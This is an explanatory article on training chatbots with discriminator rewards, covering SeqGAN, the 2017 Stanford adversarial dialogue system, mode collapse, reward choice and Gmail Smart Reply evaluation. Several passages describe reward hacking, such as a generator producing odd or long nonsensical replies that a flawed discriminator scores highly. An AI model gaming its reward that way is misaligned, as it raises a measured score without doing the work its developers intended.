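# Discriminator rewards in neural dialogue generation: training chatbots to pass as human against a learned judge

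## How a classifier can supply the reward for a dialogue model

Adversarial training uses two neural networks to teach a chatbot to write replies that pass as human. The generator is the chatbot itself. Given a message, it assigns a probability to every possible next word and so, word by word, to every possible reply. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a message and a reply and outputs the probability that a person wrote the reply. Researchers train the discriminator on a mixture of human replies and the generator's own. They train the generator by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward. The generator produces replies, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Researchers repeat both steps because a discriminator trained on an earlier version of the generator may be useless against the updated one.

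Researchers began using the method for dialogue in 2017 and returned to it in 2025 and 2026 to train large language models. It spares them from having to write down what makes a reply good. It is difficult to use because the generator (also called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing words) is trained to maximize a learned reward that is never quite right and changes whenever the generator does.

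### Dull chatbots and hand-written rewards

Most neural chatbots of 2016 followed a design that Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, had carried over from machine translation. An encoder reads the message one word at a time and ends with a vector of numbers that stands for the whole of it. A decoder starts from that vector and gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of coming first in the reply, then a probability of coming second given the first word, and so on up to an end marker. Training is by maximum likelihood. For a message x and the human reply y, it adjusts the network's weights to raise

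log p(y | x) = Σ log p(next word of y | x and the words of y so far).

Vinyals and Le trained their dialogue model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, without using a reward. They treated each line as the reply to the line before, even though the same character may well be speaking both.

Vinyals and Le's model could hold a simple conversation. It correctly answered that cats have tails and no wings, but it also answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that the model's training objective, predicting the next line, doesn't capture the purpose of conversation, which is to exchange information over a longer stretch.

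The most notorious symptom was dullness. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) showed that a model trained on 20 million subtitle pairs ranked "I don't know" as the top reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" On the age question, that reply had an average log-probability of −0.79, against −1.64 for "Twenty-five". The phrase is common, appearing in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data, and it fits nearly any question. The probability of a specific answer is split among all the possible names or ages, so each one is unlikely on its own.

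This is arguably as much a fault of the search as of the training. Even a model that matched human replies perfectly would rank "I don't know" first if that were the most common single reply, and the bot turns dull because it always picks the top-ranked reply. Li and colleagues recovered a good part of the variety without retraining the reply model. They generated long lists of candidates and re-ranked them based partly on how well each reply predicted the message. On Twitter data, the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.270.

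Others changed the training. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote down what a good reply does and rewarded it, while two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns. Their reward had three terms:

- ease of answering, with weight 0.25: how unlikely the reply is to provoke one of eight dull responses from a list that the researchers compiled by hand
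- new information, with weight 0.25: how much the reply differs from the same speaker's previous turn
- coherence, with weight 0.5: how well the reply and the preceding turns predict each other

Conversations lasted longer, but in both of the paper's sample dialogues the trained model still says "I don't know what you are talking about", which is on the list of eight, within seven turns.

A learned reward was appealing because every term and weight in the earlier hand-written reward was somebody's guess about conversation. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), much the same Stanford team, Li, Monroe and colleagues, argued that no hand-written reward covers everything that matters. They proposed borrowing from the Turing test by rewarding replies that are indistinguishable from human ones and letting a classifier find the differences. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches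 to Conversational AI* gives a reason to expect this to fix dull replies in particular. Most people don't answer "I don't know" all the time, so a discriminator should have little trouble catching a bot that does.

### The generative adversarial network

The two-network scheme comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a generator G that turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D that outputs the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, one and the same quantity:

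V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E is an average over real images x in the first term and over random noise in the second. V is high when D gives real images scores near 1 and generated images scores near 0. Training alternates between one or a few steps on D and one step on G.

The step on G works because D's score changes smoothly with G's weights. An image is a grid of numbers, and making one pixel slightly brighter shifts D's output slightly. Calculus therefore gives the direction in which to move each pixel, and so each weight in G, to raise D's score. G never receives training images as input, and all its information about them comes through D.

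Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has a single solution, in which G reproduces the data distribution exactly and D outputs 1/2 for everything. Their proof that training reaches this solution assumes that both networks have enough capacity to represent any distribution, that D reaches its optimum in every round, and that updates to G are small enough. No real system meets these conditions. They also warned that if G is trained for long without updating D, it can start to map many different noise inputs to the same output. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and it is now known as mode collapse. A chatbot with mode collapse gives only a few kinds of reply, although human replies are varied.

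### Getting the signal through to words

Because words are discrete, the discriminator's gradient can't pass directly back to the generator. The gradient recommends a slight change to the output, but as *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out, most slight changes don't correspond to any word. A decoder that has picked "fine", for example, can't make it one percent more like "tired". Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on adversarial networks lists three possible solutions: using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm; replacing the hard choice of a word with a smooth approximation during training; or having the generator output continuous values and converting them to words afterwards.

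Yu and colleagues took REINFORCE. They treated the generator as a policy whose state is the sentence so far and whose action is the next word. After the policy has sampled a whole reply y to a message x, the discriminator returns a reward R, and the update moves the policy's weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the reply and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes this reply more likely. If R exceeds b, the reply becomes more likely, and if R falls short of b, less. Nothing has to flow back through the discriminator. It could be a black box, or a person with a scorecard.

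The baseline, b, is an estimate of the policy's expected reward. Without it, any reward between 0 and 1 would make the sampled reply more likely, even if the reply was bad, and good replies would gain over bad ones only on average across many samples. Subtracting b removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

SeqGAN first trains the generator by maximum likelihood, then trains the discriminator on real and generated sequences. The two then alternate. The generator samples sequences and updates on their rewards for some steps, then the discriminator trains again on real data and an equal number of new samples from the current generator. A single score for a finished sentence would reward every word in it equally, regardless of which words helped or hurt. To address this credit assignment problem, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial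 sentence several times and used the discriminator's average score for the completions as the reward for the latest word. They reported better results than maximum likelihood on poems, speeches and music.

Policy gradient gives the generator less information to learn from, however. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the generator in an ordinary adversarial network as a strange kind of reinforcement learner, different from the usual kind because it has access to the gradients of its reward as well as the reward itself, and because the reward function changes as the discriminator learns. A generator that produces words doesn't have those gradients, so it has to learn by trial and error from one number per attempt. The reward function still changes, so a response that scored high earlier in training may not score high later.

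### Three replies, worked through

How much the changing reward matters is easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose that for some message people give a certain reply with probability p and the model gives it with probability q. The discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, so its best score D for that reply is the value that maximizes p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014:

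D = p / (p + q).

A reply scores above 0.5 if people give it more often than the model does, and below 0.5 if the model overuses it. For example, if people answer "I don't know" to one message in 200 and a bot always answers that way, the reply scores 0.005/1.005, or about 0.005. This low score illustrates the survey's argument about dull bots.

Now take the message "How was your day?" and let there be only three replies.

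| Reply | Humans (p) | Model (q) | Score D | Score after retraining on a model that only says "Don't ask" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.385 | 1 |
| "Tiring" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.667 | 1 |
| "Don't ask" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.800 | 0.167 |

The model produces "Fine" more often than people do and the other two replies less often, so "Fine" has the lowest score in the fourth column. The model's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.385 + 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.448. With that as the baseline, "Fine" scores below it and becomes less likely, while "Tiring" and "Don't ask" score above it and become more likely. All three changes bring the model closer to people, so a small update against an up-to-date discriminator improves it.

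Continued training against a frozen discriminator, one that researchers train once and then hold fixed, pushes the policy toward a single reply. The expected reward is a weighted average of three constants, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest. The best policy therefore says "Don't ask" every time, for an expected reward of 0.8. During training, the policy passes through or near the human mixture but does not stay there. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against any fixed discriminator produces only the output which that discriminator rates most likely to be real, and that every ordinary generator update is a partial collapse in that direction.

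A co-trained discriminator reacts to the collapse because researchers keep retraining it on the current policy's replies. Retrained on the collapsed policy, it gives "Don't ask" a score of 0.2/1.2, or 0.167, and gives the other two replies a score of 1, since people use them and the policy never does. The reward now steers the policy away from "Don't ask", even though a fifth of people say it. If the policy then collapses onto "Fine", retraining lowers that reply's score to 0.5/1.5, or 0.333, and returns "Don't ask" to 1. However, policy gradient only adjusts replies that the policy samples. A policy that has almost stopped saying "Fine" will seldom receive the high reward for it, so it can stay collapsed for a long time after its usual reply starts to score poorly.

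Metz and colleagues reproduced this cycle with a small adversarial network trained on points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time, moving from one to another without ever spreading out. When they computed each generator update to account for the discriminator's next ten updates, the generator covered all eight. On a harder set of 1,000 digit combinations, with a discriminator a quarter the size of the generator, this lookahead raised the number of combinations generated from about 31 to about 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the number was already 628 without the lookahead and rose to 817 with it. This seems like good evidence that collapse comes largely from the generator's updates ignoring how the discriminator will respond. However, the method sends gradients from the generated samples through the discriminator's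 learning steps, so it doesn't carry over directly to words, which are discrete.

If the policy reaches 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every reply scores 0.5. The baseline is also 0.5, so the difference is zero and the reward gives the policy no further direction. This is the solution of the 2014 game. Whether training settles there or keeps circling depends on how far the policy moves between discriminator updates.

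One common way to limit the movement is to penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The three replies illustrate this. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If the original model is the reference and the scores stay frozen, the best policy at β = 0.2 gives the replies probabilities of 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, which are close to people's. At β = 0.05 the probabilities are 0.003, 0.17 and 0.82, so the policy collapses again. β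 has to be tuned because the reward doesn't determine which value is right.

### The choice of reward changes the target

So far the reward has been D itself, but any increasing function of D would also give higher rewards to replies that look more human. If the discriminator's scores are frozen, the choice of function hardly matters, because the best policy is always to reply "Don't ask". If the discriminator is updated as the policy changes, the expected reward measures a distance between the model's replies and people's, and the function determines which distance. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) derives the distance for four functions. The middle column gives the rewards for "Fine", "Tiring" and "Don't ask" under the original model.

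| Reward | Values in the example | Bounded? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.47, 0.69, 1.39 | no | reverse KL |
| log(1 + D/(1 − D)) | 0.49, 1.10, 1.61 | below only | one half of Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.79, 1.41, 2.00 | below only | squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.385, 0.667, 0.800 | yes, between 0 and 1 | Vincze–Le Cam |

With the best possible discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p/q, so the log-odds reward in the top row is log(p/q). Its average over the model's own replies is −Σ q log(q/p), the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q).

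The direction of the KL divergence strongly affects which mistakes are penalized most. If a model never replies "Don't ask" and splits its replies 0.625 to 0.375 between "Fine" and "Tiring", its reverse KL divergence from people is only 0.22, but its forward KL divergence is infinite because people sometimes give the reply it leaves out. If a model instead matches people 99% of the time and otherwise prints gibberish that no person would write, its forward divergence is 0.01 and its reverse divergence is infinite. A log-odds reward therefore penalizes inhuman replies heavily and missing replies lightly, which is the sense in which reverse KL favours few modes.

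The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* attributes mode collapse to the training procedure rather than to reverse KL, for two reasons. Minimizing reverse KL drops kinds of output only when the model lacks the capacity to fit them all, but real adversarial networks often produce far fewer kinds than their capacity allows. Networks that minimize an approximation of forward KL also collapse. The three-reply example fits this explanation, since its collapse came from optimizing against outdated scores.

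Using D itself as the reward gives an expected value of 1/2 − Δ/4, where

Δ = Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution is the human one, and it can't exceed 2. For the original model Δ is 0.209, which gives back the expected reward of 0.448. The model that never says "Don't ask" has a Δ of 0.22, and the one with 1% gibberish has a Δ of about 0.01. No single mistake costs an infinite amount. Damani and colleagues prefer this reward largely for that reason, since unbounded rewards make policy-gradient updates noisy. The flip side is a rather gentle penalty for lost variety: dropping a reply that a fifth of people give lowers the expected reward only from 0.5 to 0.444.

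Strictly, policy-gradient updates with D as the reward descend the KL divergence from the human distribution to an even blend of human and model replies, rather than the closely related Vincze–Le Cam divergence. The updates treat the scores as constants, but the D in the Vincze–Le Cam formula changes with the policy. The formula's gradient therefore weights each reply by D², while the update weights it by D. For the log-odds reward, treating the scores as constants doesn't change the gradient. Both divergences reach their minimum when the model matches people.

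All of these results, from D = p/(p + q) onwards, assume a discriminator that is retrained to its optimum after every change in the policy. A real discriminator is a neural network trained on limited examples for a limited number of steps, so it can overfit or underfit. It is least reliable on replies that neither people nor the current policy ever produce. For those replies, p and q are both zero, so the formula is undefined and the network's score could be anything. Training the policy to raise its score may lead it to produce exactly those replies. If some odd string of words scores 0.95, producing it is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A frozen discriminator will keep rewarding that string, while a co-trained one can stop, but only after the policy has produced the string often enough for it to appear among the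 discriminator's training examples.

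## The 2017 Stanford system and why its training broke down

Li and colleagues at Stanford trained an encoder-decoder chatbot on film subtitles by maximum likelihood, then tried to improve it using REINFORCE, with rewards from a discriminator trained alongside it. They reported that training collapsed within hours when they used the discriminator's reward alone. It became stable only when they mixed maximum likelihood updates back in. Human judges clearly preferred the result to the group's earlier re-ranking method, but it is hard to say how much the discriminator contributed to that preference.

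### Two networks and a critic

The generator takes the two preceding turns of a conversation, joined into one text, and produces the next turn. Longer histories hardly improved the plain encoder-decoder model, so Li and colleagues used only two turns. They added an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder use the individual words of the history at every step instead of relying on a single vector for the whole history.

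The discriminator takes the same history plus a candidate reply. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, encodes each turn as a vector. A second recurrent network combines those vectors into one vector for the whole exchange, from which a final layer computes the score D. The discriminator needs the history because "I'm sixteen" is something a human would say, and a classifier given only the reply would have no basis for penalizing it as an answer to "Where are you going?"

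D is the reward, and the generator's update has the same form as SeqGAN's. The baseline comes from a third network, the critic, which predicts from the history what reward the current policy will earn. Li and colleagues trained it to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. The baseline varies from message to message, so a score of 0.4 can count as a success on a hard message and a failure on an easy one. In the paper's formula, the baseline also depends on the reply, but according to a footnote the critic's input is only the history. This makes sense because a critic with access to the reply could learn to predict its reward exactly, and the difference between the reward and the baseline would then always be zero.

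Both main networks need pre-training. Li and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood on OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film subtitles. They then had it reply to some of the training messages and trained the discriminator to tell those replies from human ones. Half of the generator's replies came from random sampling. The other half came from beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial replies at each word. They re-ranked the beam-search replies using the group's 2015 mutual-information method, which scores a reply by how well it predicts the message. Sampling tends to produce odd replies and beam search dull ones, so the discriminator started out with examples of both faults.

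The main loop then alternates as in SeqGAN, with five discriminator updates for every generator update. This ratio keeps the discriminator near its optimum for the current policy, as the formula D = p/(p + q) requires. It also makes the discriminator very accurate, which turned out to be a problem.

### Which words earned the reward

Li and colleagues illustrate credit assignment with the message "what's your name", to which the human replies "I am John" and the generator replies "I don't know". The discriminator gives the generator's reply a low score, and plain REINFORCE applies that score to every word in it, including "I", which also begins the human reply. A sensible scheme would treat "I" as neutral and penalize "don't" and "know".

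Given enough samples, plain REINFORCE would also learn not to penalize "I", since the word also appears in replies that score well. To speed this up, Li and colleagues gave each word its own reward, a variant they call REGS ("reward for every generation step"). The update becomes a sum over words, in which each word's probability rises or falls according to the score of the reply up to and including that word. But a discriminator trained on finished replies can't give a meaningful score to a fragment like "I don't".

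Their first remedy, taken from SeqGAN, samples five completions of each fragment and averages the scores. Suppose the baseline is 0.40 and "I don't know" scores 0.10. With invented but reasonable scores for the fragments, the two methods compare as follows.

| Word | Average score of the reply so far | Reward minus baseline, plain REINFORCE | Reward minus baseline, REGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 |
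| "don't" | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| "know" | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

"I" scores 0.40 because some of its completions are replies like "I am John". Once "don't" follows, few good completions remain.

This takes a lot of computation. A reply of 20 words needs 5 × 20 = 100 sampled sequences, and one batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single GPU. Li and colleagues called that intractable for a dataset of their size and spread the sampling over eight GPUs.

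The faster remedy is to train the discriminator on fragments, with the beginnings of human replies as positive examples and the beginnings of machine replies as negative ones. Using every fragment leads to overfitting, because the first word of a reply then appears in all of that reply's training examples. Li and colleagues therefore drew one random fragment from each reply, a method they took from the training of the Go program AlphaGo. This avoids sampling completions but makes the discriminator less accurate, since a fragment such as "I" carries almost no evidence about who wrote it. They found that completing the fragments worked better when training time allowed it.

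Five completions may still be too few. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2017) varied the number when they used the same technique to train translation models in *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. With five or ten completions, training was unstable or failed to beat the pre-trained model. Fifteen raised BLEU on their development set from 36.87 to 37.34, twenty raised it to 38.58, and thirty added little more. The same threshold may not apply to dialogue, because their sentences and models were different, but the results suggest that Stanford's word-level rewards were noisy.

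### How the training collapsed

Plain REINFORCE also broke down, so noise in the word-level rewards can't fully explain the failure. In both versions, perplexity rose sharply after a few hours of training, even though the generator had started from a pre-trained model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 40 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next human word as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. Some rise is natural when a policy shifts probability from other human replies to a few well-rewarded ones, but a rise that doesn't stop means the model is losing what it learned in pre-training.

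Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a few unlucky updates that make the generator slightly worse. The discriminator then becomes extremely good at recognizing the generator's replies, so every reply the generator samples earns a reward close to zero. These rewards show that the replies are bad, but not what a good one would look like. The generator is very unlikely to find a good reply by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, there are about 10^44 strings of ten words, and only a minute fraction of them would pass as an answer to any given message.

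Given the theory of the ideal discriminator, this looks less like bad luck. In the three-reply example, people sometimes gave each of the replies the model could produce, so every score was informative. A real generator mostly produces replies that nobody has given to that message. For those replies p is practically zero, so the ideal discriminator's score, p/(p + q), is too, whether the reply is nearly right or gibberish. An imperfect discriminator might give the near miss 0.3 and the gibberish 0.01, and the generator can learn from that difference. The difference disappears as the discriminator approaches perfection.

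Li and colleagues saw the generator get worse, whereas equal rewards should only stall its training. The critic's baseline probably explains the decline. Suppose the critic has learned to predict a reward of 0.4, and rewards suddenly drop to 0.01. Until the critic adjusts, every sampled reply falls 0.39 short of the prediction, and each update makes the replies the generator has just produced less likely. The lost probability shifts to replies it didn't sample, and nearly all of those are nonsense, which the discriminator recognizes even more easily. Once the critic has learned to predict 0.01, the differences between rewards and predictions shrink to almost nothing, leaving no signal that could help the generator recover.

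Other teams had similar problems. *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2018) reports that a discriminator that scored whole replies learned very quickly, gave mostly extreme scores and left the generator producing mostly generic replies. Training with policy gradient and word-level scores was also unstable. *DAL* (2019), which trains one generator to answer messages and another to guess the message from the answer, describes the collapse almost exactly as Li and colleagues do. In some batches, the discriminator is so much better than the generator that it classifies every reply correctly.

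The most direct test comes from translation. Yang and colleagues pre-trained five discriminators to accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and started adversarial training from each. Translations came out poorly with the two strongest and the two weakest. They suggest that a discriminator that is too strong penalizes everything, while one that is too weak pushes the generator in random directions. Starting accuracy mattered this much even though the reward also included a BLEU term, which should have softened the effect of a bad discriminator. They settled on about 80%. (In 2026 Damani and colleagues still trained their discriminator alone for 20 steps before the first generator update.) The Stanford discriminator was probably well above 80% for most of the training, since a separately trained classifier could still tell the finished system's replies from human ones about 90% of the time.

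### Updates on human replies

Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating adversarial training with ordinary training on human replies. After each policy-gradient update, they also updated the generator on the human reply, with a fixed reward of 1. Without a baseline, this update is ∇ log π(human reply | x), the same maximum likelihood update used in pre-training. The technique is called teacher forcing because the model learns to predict each word from the teacher's preceding words, here those of the human reply, instead of its own.

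*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) repeats an identity from earlier work that helps explain why this is effective. Maximum likelihood is equivalent, on average, to policy gradient with a reward of p/q, the ratio of the human to the model probability. The model gives the three replies "Fine", "Tiring" and "Don't ask" 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and their rewards are 0.625, 2 and 4. Their weights in the average update are therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which are exactly the human frequencies. A generator that has to sample its own replies gets the high reward for a good reply only if it happens to produce that reply. Training on human replies gives the same average update without the generator having to find good replies by sampling.

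Wu, Xia and colleagues offer another explanation in *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They applied maximum likelihood to a random half of their training batches, and they suspect that this keeps the updates smooth and so reduces the noise of policy gradient, which in their system relied on a single sampled translation per sentence. Both effects are probably real.

Li and colleagues also proposed a more selective version. The discriminator scores the human reply, and the generator learns from it only if the score exceeds the baseline, weighted by that score. In the three-reply example the baseline was 0.448, so the generator would skip "Fine" at 0.385 and learn from "Tiring" and "Don't ask", the two replies it underuses. This looks better than treating all human replies alike, but the advantage would disappear when it would help the generator most. A discriminator that separates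 human from generated replies perfectly gives every human reply a score near 1, so the method would become ordinary maximum likelihood. The paper doesn't compare the two versions.

Neither version guarantees stability. In the documentation for the released code, *Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li warns that the model can "explode" after tens of hours of training, even though the code includes the updates on human replies by default. Li recommends reducing a setting that scales the learning rate. Wu and colleagues also found the generator's learning rate critical. Their training was unstable at 0.2, slow at 0.002 and successful at 0.02, while changes to the discriminator's learning rate made little difference. This fits the idea that training breaks down when the policy moves too far between updates of the discriminator.

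The Stanford chatbot was trained by ordinary maximum likelihood throughout pre-training and in every second update of the generator afterwards. Its successors also mix likelihood training with adversarial training. *DAL* adds a round of maximum likelihood after each adversarial update, and Yang and colleagues did the same in translation. In *ARAML*, Ke, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe the Stanford system as SeqGAN with a likelihood objective added, which seems fair.

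Ke and colleagues dropped policy gradient altogether. They replaced a few words in each human reply and trained the generator by maximum likelihood on the altered replies, with weights proportional to exp(D), where D is the discriminator's score. Because these replies stay close to human text, training doesn't depend on the generator producing a good reply on its own. Training was more stable, but the discriminator had much less influence, since an altered reply with a score of 1 counted only about 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0.

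A text generator can be trained without maximum likelihood. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained one from random weights using only a discriminator, though it wrote single sentences rather than replies to messages. They needed very large batches to reduce the noise, a reward for every word, and several forms of regularization to limit how closely the discriminator could fit its training data. By their measures of quality and variety, the result was comparable to a model trained by maximum likelihood. Its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood model. This was a clear advance on earlier attempts, but it gives little reason to prefer the harder method.

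Maximum likelihood training teaches a model to continue text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The adversarial updates use policy gradient, which trains the model on replies it wrote itself. If the discriminator improved the Stanford chatbot, this is one plausible way it did so.

### What the judges preferred

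For the human evaluation, Li and colleagues took 200 random items and showed three crowdworkers the message with two replies, one from the adversarially trained system and one from the mutual-information re-ranking method. The workers chose the better reply or declared a tie. They also compared three-turn conversations in which each system talked to itself. Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), adds that the judges were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the message and context. It also reports how the group's 2016 system, which used a hand-written reward, compared with the re-ranking method.

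| System | Test | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward (2016) | single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Hand-written reward (2016) | five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Discriminator reward (2017) | single reply | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Discriminator reward (2017) | three-turn conversation | 72% | 10% | 18% |

If the single-reply figures are percentages of items, the adversarial system won 124 comparisons and lost 36, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The re-ranking method was also a reasonable baseline, since it was designed to make replies more specific.

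Li and colleagues point out that the hand-written reward improved only conversations, whereas the learned reward also improved single replies. They take this as confirmation that the learned reward is more general. But the systems differ in how far ahead they optimize as well as in where the reward comes from. The 2016 system was trained to maximize its reward over up to five turns, so its creators never expected single replies to improve much.

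A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues don't report a control for the extra likelihood training. To isolate the discriminator's contribution, they would need to give the same pre-trained generator the same number of additional updates on human replies, without the adversarial updates, and ask judges to compare the two models. The study's judges also chose the better of two machines, so the results don't show whether anyone would have mistaken either for a person, which was the stated goal.

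Li and colleagues also used several hand-made measures against dull and repetitive replies:

- They removed training examples whose replies were shorter than five words, which by their account improved quality significantly.
- They raised the learning rate for replies with rare, distinctive words and lowered it for generic ones. A cap kept very rare words from dominating.
- During beam search they penalized candidates that branched off from the same partial reply, to keep the list of candidates varied.
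- They penalized words that the reply had already used, apart from very common ones like "the". This dramatically reduced replies such as "no. no. no. no."

They applied these measures to the plain encoder-decoder models too, so the measures shouldn't account for the adversarial system's lead. But the measures are a little awkward for the argument that a learned reward makes guesses about good conversation unnecessary, since each one is such a guess.

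The published samples suggest that the training did not eliminate dull replies. Some replies are good. Asked "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?", the plain model answers that it isn't a doctor, while the system with word-level rewards answers "A few months, I guess." But among about thirty sample messages, the plain REINFORCE version answers "i don't know what to do" to three unrelated ones, including a question about how "we" paid for some suits. The version with word-level rewards says "i don't think so" three times, once in reply to the remark that somebody probably flushed their pet snake down the toilet. A discriminator that had learned to catch overused replies should have made these rare. Possibly it didn't because the likelihood updates kept training the generator to match how common such phrases are in subtitles.

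### The missing gain in translation

Li and colleagues tried the same training on machine translation in preliminary experiments and saw no clear improvement. They conjecture that adversarial training helps most when a model's outputs differ greatly from human ones, which they associate with tasks that have many acceptable outputs. A sentence has far fewer acceptable translations than a conversational message has acceptable replies, so a discriminator has less to correct.

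The explanation is plausible, but two other teams improved translation the same year. Wu and colleagues raised BLEU from 29.97 to 31.91 for English to French and from 23.87 to 26.98 for German to English. On 500 English sentences, three evaluators preferred the team's French translations 59.4% of the time to those of a model trained to maximize BLEU directly. These results share a weakness with Stanford's because half of the additional training was ordinary likelihood training.

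Yang and colleagues came closer to a proper control. They pre-trained their translation model by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then ran the same procedure with different rewards.

| Reward | Chinese to English (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained model) | 33.94 | 21.2 |
| BLEU only | 34.52 | 21.75 |
| Discriminator only | 35.05 | 22.1 |
| Both | 35.77 | 22.89 |

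Training included updates on human translations whichever reward was used. Even if those updates produced the entire 0.58-point gain in the BLEU-only run from Chinese to English, the discriminator would still account for about half a point of the 1.11 gained with its reward. From English to German, it would account for about a third of a point. These effects are modest, and on a stronger model, the Transformer, the discriminator's reward gained only about half a point in total. But they are evidence that a co-trained discriminator can contribute something beyond more likelihood training, even in a task where Li and colleagues expected little. If Li and colleagues used five completions per fragment in translation too, that may be why they saw no gain there, since Yang and colleagues' model didn't improve with so few either.

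## Can a discriminator's verdict be trusted? Gmail's Smart Reply and the Stanford checks

The human evaluation at Stanford did not establish whether the chatbot's replies could pass as human. An easy way to test this, called adversarial evaluation, is to train a new classifier to tell the finished system's replies from human ones, then measure its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. If the classifier does no better than chance, the replies may be indistinguishable from human ones, or the classifier may be bad. The same doubt applies to training, where a classifier of this kind supplies the reward.

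Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues ran into this when they introduced the method in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). They had two models complete the last fifth of sentences from books. A classifier that only counted words recognized the standard model's endings with 78% accuracy, while a recurrent network that read the words in order reached 89%. Both classifiers were less accurate on the other model's endings, so both ranked that model higher, but neither accuracy figure measures how human the endings were.

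### The Smart Reply experiment

Smart Reply was a feature of Google's Inbox by Gmail that suggested short answers to an email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reports that the feature helped with 10% of the app's mobile replies. Its core was an encoder-decoder model trained by maximum likelihood. For privacy reasons, Google's engineers could see only aggregate statistics on anonymized sentences that many users had written. They couldn't show people the emails and ask them to rate the replies, so an automatic judge would have been very useful.

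In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a generator in the same way as Smart Reply's production model and held it fixed. They then took emails set aside from the same collection, replaced half of the human replies with samples from the generator, and trained a recurrent network as a discriminator to tell which replies were human. It was right 62.5% of the time. They found this somewhat unexpected, since the discriminator was no more powerful than the generator whose flaws it had to find.

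To see what the discriminator had learned, they sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score and again by the generator's probability. The discriminator's score rose strongly with length. Encoder-decoder models are known to favor short replies, so length was a real clue to whether a person had written a reply, but the discriminator relied on it too heavily and gave high scores to long replies that made no sense. A generator trained against this discriminator could have raised its reward by producing longer replies, even nonsensical ones.

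Among replies of equal length, the discriminator tended to score rarer wording higher. For "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's top one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the discriminator's were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah". "Thank you", which the generator ranked highly, never appeared among the discriminator's top replies.

"Ya" can score higher than "Yes" only because the generator underuses it, not because it is the better answer. Suppose people answer "Yes" 40% of the time and the generator 50%, while people answer "Ya" 2% of the time and the generator 1%. The ideal score is p/(p + q), where p is how often people give a reply and q is how often the generator does. That is 0.44 for "Yes" and 0.67 for "Ya". So even a perfect discriminator doesn't rank individual replies by quality.

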